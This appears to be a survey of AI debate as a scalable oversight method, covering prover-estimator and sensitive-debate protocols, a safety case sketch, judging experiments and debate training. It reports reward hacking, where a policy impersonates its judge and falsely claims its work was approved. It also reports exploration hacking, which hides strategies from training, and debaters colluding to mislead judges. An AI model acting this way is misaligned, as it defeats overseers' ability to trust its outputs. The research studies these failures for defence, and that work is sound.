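Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version of a protocol that first appeared in 2025. A *prover* answers a question and defends the answer, while an *estimator* only says how likely each claim is to be true. The game goes as follows:

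1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward if its answer matches one drawn at random using that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These can include how the subclaims are related, such as "exactly one of them is false".
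4. A trusted random process draws a true or false value for each subclaim from these probabilities. A fixed rule then works out whether the values make the original claim true.
5. The prover gains if the estimator's earlier probability was off in the direction it predicted, and loses if it was off in the other direction. The estimator receives the opposite amount.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

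Rounds count down from d to 0, and the prover's reward in round k is

$$r_k = \frac{1}{\rho^{k}}\; a_k\,(m_k - \hat p_k)$$

Here p̂ₖ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. The outcome mₖ is 1 if the drawn values make the claim true and 0 if they don't. The prover's prediction aₖ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The constant ρ > 1 makes each round count more than the one before.

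For example, suppose the estimator gives a claim a 40% chance and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply a 70% chance, the prover gains an average of 0.3 times the round's weight. The estimator can avoid this loss by staying consistent at 40%, but if the claim is true, its estimates for the subclaims must also contain an error. An honest prover follows the error through successive subclaims until the estimator gives inconsistent probabilities or a person judges the final claim. The increasing weights are meant to ensure that this late gain outweighs the prover's earlier losses.

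Now suppose a dishonest prover uses the argument with 100 steps and one hidden error. The estimator says that exactly one step is false and that it could be any of them, so each step has a 99% chance of being true. This fits its view that the conclusion is false. The prover picks a step, says that 99% is too low, and sends it to a person. It gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true, and loses 0.99 in the remaining case:

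$$0.99 \times 0.01 \;-\; 0.01 \times 0.99 \;=\; 0$$

It could do better only by knowing where the error is. If neither side can find the flaw, the liar gains nothing from the argument, whereas in the older game it would have won.

### Probabilities that the prover cannot beat

The general proof relies on *computational indistinguishability*. The estimator's probabilities can be wrong as long as the prover, with its limited computing power, can't tell answers drawn from them apart from the true answers. Similarly, a weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" doesn't know whether it will rain, but nobody with the same information can make money by betting against the forecasts. The prover earns the later rewards only by predicting the estimator's errors, so with such probabilities it can expect to gain almost nothing from those rounds.

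To show that these probabilities exist, the proof starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If some test based on the prover's strategy can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to reduce the discrepancy. A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of adjustments, so the resulting estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. However, nobody could build the estimator this way, because each adjustment requires the true answers, so training would have to find it by other means.

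The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The 100-step example is easy because the estimator can spread doubt evenly across the steps, but in general a long argument has to be divided over several rounds with a few subclaims each.

### The stability condition

An estimator can also use the 99% strategy against a true claim. If all 100 steps are true, it can still claim that one is false and that it can't tell which. Whichever step the prover picks, the estimator's probability is off by only 0.01.

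Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. Suppose the estimator's answer to each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for every such ε, however the errors are arranged. For a chain of 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion false with certainty.

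By comparison, if 66 of 99 papers support a drug, at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most of the literature supports it. To deny that claim, an estimator therefore has to assign each supporting paper about a one in four chance of being wrong, which gives the prover a large error to exploit. Here ρ is about 4.

Because of instability, the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows quickly with the number of rounds, d, and is on the order of ρᵈ. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 10 billion if ρ is 100.

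An honest prover needs a stable argument to be sure of winning, but an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from winning without one. If a correct answer has only unstable arguments, the prover will receive a low payoff for it. So the protocol does not distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. It rejects both, which is safer than accepting both but excludes much of mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

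If the conditions hold, the prover answers almost all questions correctly at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which it commits to a strategy first. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It also requires that the prover can answer all of its own subclaims. Developers could use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training had worked, because the payoff falls below a known threshold if the prover often lies or can't find stable arguments.

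The main theorem in the original paper contained an error. The paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the revised paper as co-authors.

### Sampling steps at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic first checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors. If it is too sensitive, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that subclaim, until a person judges the last claim.

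If the proposer claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 are misrepresented, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If the proposer claims only 50 supporting papers, a single misrepresented one could change the majority, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. The critic would then object that the argument is too sensitive, which it can do without knowing which papers are misrepresented.

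For less symmetrical arguments, the critic calculates how often to pick each subclaim. It gives subclaim i a weight tᵢ and solves

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \ge 0, \;\; \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1$$

for every set B of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion. It then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. This ρ, known as *fractional block sensitivity*, is exactly the number in the stability condition, so the new protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

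If the original answer is false, the critic picks a false subclaim in each round with probability at least 1/ρ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the false answer, and 300 debates expose it about 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking all of them would mean judging almost a million subclaims.

The new guarantee is stronger because it holds for every individual question, not just on average, and because honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways, which probably makes it harder to learn.

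Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The critic and judge together need at least on the order of ρᵈ queries to human judgement, counting the critic's predictions of what a person would say. When an argument is a chain of necessary steps that each rest on a separate judgement, this is about as much work as checking every step. To do better, a protocol would have to exploit some knowledge of how people make judgements. Classical proof systems gain a lot of power by inspecting the judge's algorithm, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person.

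### What a safety case would still have to assume

Even a perfect protocol would be only one part of an argument that a trained model is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines what the whole argument might look like for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent would work in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours at a time and send back something like a research paper. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate as its example protocol. The table separates the proofs from the other premises.

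| Premise | Proposed support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game's equilibrium | A proof about the protocol | Theorem, under conditions such as stability |
| Training reaches that equilibrium | Diminishing returns from further training, plus evidence that the model has not avoided better strategies | Mostly a hope |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as exploring every possible argument | A proof about the protocol | Theorem, under the same conditions |
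| Exploring every argument would lead to the truth | Trials with human judges on questions with known answers | Open, and partly testable |
| Useful questions have stable arguments | None yet | Open |
| The model stays honest after deployment | Continued debate training on its answers and actions | Depends on the training setup |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | The offline datacentre, regular resets and restricted tasks | Depends on the deployment |

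The existence of an equilibrium in prover-estimator debate is far from a guarantee that training will reach it. Efficient algorithms exist for games small enough to write out as a table of strategies, but debate between language models is too large for that. The main concern in the proposal is *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. No known method reliably rules this out. One suggestion is to keep training the estimator against a fixed prover. If the prover's reward barely falls, that reward probably didn't depend on the estimator holding back.

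Debate may also be unable to reach some truths. Some research judgements depend on having seen many similar cases, and a model may be unable to turn this experience into an argument that people can check. Researchers who outlined a safety case based on debate did not think that developers could make a strong one in 2025. The theory has improved since then, but most of the premises about training and human judgement are still open. The error in the original theorem also shows that a safety case should not assume that a new proof is correct.

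### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete attempt to train prover-estimator debate with language models. Both players started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle that decided whether claims were true.

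The estimator learned after every batch of debates, and the prover after every fifth batch. This schedule follows the theory, in which the estimator should adapt before the prover changes. But training lasted at most 100 rounds, so the prover was updated no more than about 20 times.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probability errors varied widely between batches. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs had moved from the original model's, was almost flat. Longer runs with 3B and 8B parameter models showed similar problems, although the 8B run completed only 120 rounds in four days.

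In a sample debate from the 3B model, the game took a degenerate form. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 50%, indicating complete uncertainty, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou also state that the players learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but their measurements don't support this, because the prover barely changed and so can't have learned much of a strategy. They attribute the failure to a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. The experiment can't separate such a mismatch from the effects of small models, shallow debates, a noisy oracle and very short prover training.

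The estimator's training also differed from the theory. It learned from the oracle's verdicts on individual subclaims, whereas in the original game its reward is the opposite of the prover's and a person judges only the final claim. The extra supervision should have made the estimator's job easier, so its poor results suggest that the reading task itself was hard for it.

The theorems assume a prover that can answer its own subclaims and build stable arguments from them, and an estimator that responds well to the prover's strategy. These models met none of those conditions, so their failure shows that the right payoffs don't make up for missing abilities, but it isn't evidence against the theorems. Much larger models might split claims sensibly and give better probabilities from the start, and the experiment gives little reason to think they would fail in the same way.

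Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments. They propose making the oracle reliable and training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate before training both players together. They would then test the players on deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

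## Experiments on whether debate helps a judge decide correctly

Most experiments on debate involve no training. People or existing models play the debaters, a judge reads their speeches and picks an answer, and the researchers count how often the judge is right. Debate training depends on debates making the judge more accurate. If they don't, the judge's verdicts are unlikely to be a better reward than its unaided opinion.

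### A story that the judge has not read

Much of the early work used QuALITY, the reading test from Guan and Hou's experiment. Its texts, such as short stories, each take about 20 minutes to read. In the usual set-up, the researchers keep the correct answer and one wrong answer for each question. Two debaters have the story and each defend one answer, while the judge sees only their speeches and the lines they quote. Software checks that each quotation appears in the story, so debaters can't pass off invented lines as real, though they can still quote misleadingly.

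The first results were negative. For *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had skilled people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about a story, with pointers to key quotations. The judges could look at the story but had too little time to read it all. The arguments did not make them significantly more accurate. A follow-up the same year added a rebuttal from each side, which didn't help either.

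In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge and let skilled human debaters argue over several rounds. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

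Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer as debaters improve. They attributed 52% of errors in consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which should become more common as consultants improve. However, debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4, a leading model at the time, replaced the human debaters.

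In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters and both people and weaker models as judges. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The model judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations that the software had not verified, so they needed some safeguards. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not improve the results further.

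### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Consultancy is a natural comparison because it resembles ordinary use of a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But the judge's score in consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong.

Debate can beat consultancy by a wide margin simply because the experimenters assigned half the consultants to defend a wrong answer. A judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right, will be correct 50% of the time in that setup, but about 80% of the time if 88% of the consultants are right.

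In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and added *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose. They compared it with *open debate*, in which one debater argues for its own choice and an opponent must defend the alternative. Judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. They were much better at noticing a wrong choice in open debate, though they also rejected more correct ones.

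On tasks where the judge couldn't see the source text, the debaters' model chose correctly 88% of the time, and open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than debate. A user who wants one answer might therefore be better off trusting the consultant. In training, however, rewarding a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, because the model learns to repeat the wrong answer, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

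### When the judge can see the whole problem

Two debaters who have read a story can help a judge who hasn't. Suppose the question is why a captain turned back, and the dishonest debater quotes a line in which the captain blames a storm. The honest debater can quote the next page, where the captain admits that the storm was an excuse. The judge needs no special skill to see that the second quotation answers the question. A judge advised only by a dishonest consultant would probably never have seen it.

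Debate on QuALITY is therefore partly a way to retrieve evidence. The judge also starts close to chance on a two-way choice, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A supervisor of very capable AI may instead have all the relevant material but be unable to reason about it well enough.

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations using 128 questions from each of nine question sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than with consultancy or when guessing unaided. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than when guessing. All the judges, even the weakest, did better still when given the article, so debate conveyed only part of what the debaters knew.

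When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. On text questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues regard the GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro results as the most informative, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. On questions that combined text and images, debate made no significant difference.

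Some changes that might have improved the result did not help. Reducing the debate from three turns to one had no significant effect. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts did not noticeably change the judges' accuracy. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because they ignored better reasoning in the debate in favour of their own.

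Engels, Baek and colleagues study the size of the gap in ability between judge and debater in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and relate each side's success to a rating of its general ability. In the debate version, two Houdinis argue and the Guard judges. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the Guard did better as its general ability rose, but the Houdinis did not do better as theirs rose. This makes sense if a stronger model improves about equally at lying and at exposing lies.

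Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed in a chain where each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. They measured the gap between the first overseer and the final model in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player about 91% of the game points, the estimated success rate was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the three other games they studied. The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

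Debate therefore did best of the four, but it would still fail almost half the time at this gap. The estimate also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other. If two copies of a model cooperated to mislead the judge, the TruthfulQA result would give no reason to expect the judge to decide correctly.

### A critic that knows better than the judge

If debate sometimes helps when no information is hidden from the judge, it must do something other than retrieve information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a measurable condition that predicts when debate will help. In their game, a proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker judge, which sees the whole problem throughout, decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy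 baseline, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids. A later account, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics. The main measure was *macro-F1*. For each type of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", one calculates

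$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that are right, and R is the share of solutions of that type that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Unlike accuracy, it heavily penalizes a judge that says the same thing every time. For example, a judge that accepted every solution from a proposer that was right 60.8% of the time would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

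The table gives the macro-F1 scores and the gain in ordinary accuracy. "Solution only" means the judge saw the solution with no further argument for or against it.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain, debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 points |
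| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 points (not significant) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 points |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 points |
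| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 points (not significant) |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases. On code and logic, the gain came largely from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, because the critic gave them something concrete to check, such as an input on which a program fails. The mathematics results look weaker when compared with showing the judge the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did as well with only the solution as with a debate, so debate beat consultancy only because consultancy made the judge worse. Qwen3-4B did worse with a debate than with the solution alone.

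For code and logic, Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated debate's successes from its failures. One is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, including those two, so that advantage isn't enough for debate to succeed.

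The other condition is that the judge tests the critic's objection instead of just reporting it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and noted whether it had worked through the problem itself. The successful judges did so in at least 91% of these cases when a critic was present. For the gpt-oss judge on code, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the judge tended to just summarize the disagreement.

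The two conditions held or failed together in all five code and logic pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did, since those rates cover only correct verdicts. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fall on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit came from judges agreeing, without checking, with a critic that was usually right.

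Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict in the successful pairings. In 94–99% of cases, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as one that read the full debate. This fits the earlier finding that one turn works as well as three. A developer who only wants to label answers could therefore save money by asking for a single critique. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, where a debater can learn to answer objections.

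### Is an optional critic a debate?

A commenter on the later account objected that this is not adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer. The commenter considered the method closer to a grader with extra scaffolding and argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test real opposition. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, in which nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong, and they plan to test both kinds of game in training.

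The objection does narrow the result. Testing with a critic that reports its honest opinion shows that a second opinion from a stronger model is useful, but not that a judge can withstand a critic that gains from attacking correct answers.

The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate. Judges in consultancy tend to agree with the consultant, and macro-F1 scores lopsided verdicts lower even when both judges are guessing. Elasky and colleagues checked this for Qwen3.5-122B and its judge on code. A judge guessing at random would score 0.498 if it accepted solutions as often as the debate judge did, and 0.487 if it accepted them as often as the consultancy judge did. That difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the actual gap of 0.141 between debate and consultancy.

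They also recalculated the results with *Youden's J*, the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. A judge that guesses at random scores zero on average, however often it accepts. All five gains remained significant. So debate's advantage over consultancy is real, but it looks larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy. For the stronger Qwen pair on mathematics, a gain of 15.5 points in macro-F1 corresponds to only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. On code, giving the judge a simpler prompt cut the macro-F1 gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

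### Judges who already have an opinion

Someone judging a debate about an unfamiliar story has no reason to prefer either answer. Michael and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to judges with strong existing views or to politically charged questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this with claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited people with mainstream views and people with sceptical views, and recorded their judgments before and after a debate or a consultancy.

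Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The gain from debate was about 7 points for both mainstream judges (64.2% to 71.1%) and sceptical judges (62.0% to 69.0%). Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy, whereas consultancy tended to make them more confident whether they were right or wrong.

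Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of comparisons with 507 people and several model judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

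Among people who each judged one debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy had no significant effect, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Judging from these percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80. The debate group started well below chance, so part of its rise may be regression to the mean. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could be due to chance in groups this small. Rahman and colleagues' smaller gain, from a higher starting point, is probably a better guide to how much debate helps human judges.

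After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy on this claim was 58.4%, close to the result for the debated claim but not significantly above chance. The debate's effect may have spread to related beliefs, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

Among model judges with no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though this drop was not statistically significant, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The larger models probably already knew many of the facts, so debate could add little.

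The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then tended to make Claude Sonnet 4 more committed to whichever belief it had. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. It is hard to draw conclusions about real prejudice from these tests, because the prompt told the models both to answer from an assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if given strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may just be following the first instruction.

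In the study's jury tests, the weighted vote that worked best for people used each person's confidence after the debate as the weight, and it raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers calculated these votes afterwards from individual answers rather than having real juries vote. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments. Small-group discussion after reading a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

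Discussion could even make models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% on panels where most members began with a true belief. Members in the minority tended to give in, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on those panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

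### What separates the gains from the failures

Debate helps most clearly when the debaters can give the judge information that it lacks but can check. This is easy when only the debaters can read the story in question, but it also happened with ARC puzzles, where everyone saw the same problem. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, compared with 62.5% for the debater, but it could check a specific objection to a finished grid. Debate helped little when a model judge already had the facts or checked solutions as well as the critic did.

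A larger gap between the debaters and the judge isn't always better, because the judge must still be able to use what the debaters tell it. Gemma 7B gained nothing even from quotations out of a hidden article, and Gemma-3-4B became much less accurate after reading a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best at an intermediate gap. Results from human judges don't fit this idea well, since they were probably further from the debaters than any large model judge was and still improved. The ability to judge an argument may differ from general ability. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models have little practice at judging, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

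Studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Debate beats consultancy in most of these experiments, but its advantage over a judge working alone is much less consistent. The second comparison is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to replace a simple AI grader with a debate.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate. This is practical for code and mathematics, where correct answers are available. But nobody can measure either party's accuracy on a research proposal or a policy report without already having a reliable way to judge the answers, which is what debate is supposed to provide. Developers would have to assume that a critic's advantage on checkable tasks carries over to tasks like these.

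All these debates were also free-form, meaning that the debaters wrote ordinary speeches and did not have to divide a claim into subclaims until the judge could check one. The theorems about recursive debate therefore don't predict how these judges should perform, and the failures are not evidence against those theorems. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

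Finally, the models in these experiments had not been trained against the judge. Their developers had generally trained them to be honest, which may have made them argue less convincingly when told to defend a wrong answer. A judge that does well against such debaters could do much worse against one that has learned, from rewards over thousands of debates, which false arguments the judge accepts.

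## Training models to win debates

When training rewards a proposer for winning the judge's verdict, the main result is whether the proposer's own answers improve, rather than how accurate the judge is, because developers keep the proposer and discard the rest of the debate. A mediocre judge can be enough to improve those answers. If it accepts 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, correct answers still receive three times as much reward on average, so training will favour them.

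In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early success in debate training, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, the researchers continued the debate from each, and training made the speech that led to the better result more likely. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. It did not become more accurate when the researchers trained a consultant to persuade it without an opponent.

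By the end of training, the debater was quoting almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers from consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Because Arnesen and colleagues told each debater which answer to defend, the experiment can't show whether debate training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

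### One step of debate training

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a policy trained without a critic learned to impersonate its judge, also included a debate version that does test this. One model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. Each debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
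2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The weaker judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the proposer, it receives 6/8, or 0.75, and the critic receives 0.25.
4. The training algorithm updates the weights that the two players share, while the judge's stay fixed.

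The algorithm needs several attempts at the same turn to tell good ones from bad, so for each problem it picks one turn at random to train. If it picks the critique, it keeps one solution fixed and samples several critiques of it. If it picks the solution, it samples several solutions and gives each a single critique. About half of each batch trains each role. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player game stable, so debate took longer than the baseline to reach its best accuracy.

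### Measuring whether the judge holds up

Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and c and d are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions it rejects. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

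For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 62 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.70. The policy then becomes more persuasive but no more accurate, and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.67 to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.20. The judge's accuracy falls only from 87% to 72%, close to the 70% that a judge accepting everything would score.

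Similarly, in the run without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the reward rose. Besides impersonating the judge, the policy learned to sound authoritative, rely on unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. One late solution answered a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine numbered letters to the pile in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task was to count the different orders in which the remaining letters might be typed after lunch.

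The solution included only the orders in which letter 9 is the first one typed after lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The solution also contained claims that the critic could find no flaws, although this run had no critic, and that the judge found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

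With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer did not develop the same hacking behaviors, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### Forty-five per cent of the gap

The table shows the best accuracy that each method reached on held-out problems.

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
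| AI judge alone (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the baseline and the answer-key run that debate made up:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

This figure is rough because it is a ratio of two small differences, and each accuracy is uncertain by about a point. The answer-key result also comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

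The two-point gain also understates the practical difference, because it compares each run at its peak accuracy. The baseline's accuracy fell after its peak, while debate's levelled off, so a developer with no answer key to show when to stop training would lose much more accuracy without a critic.

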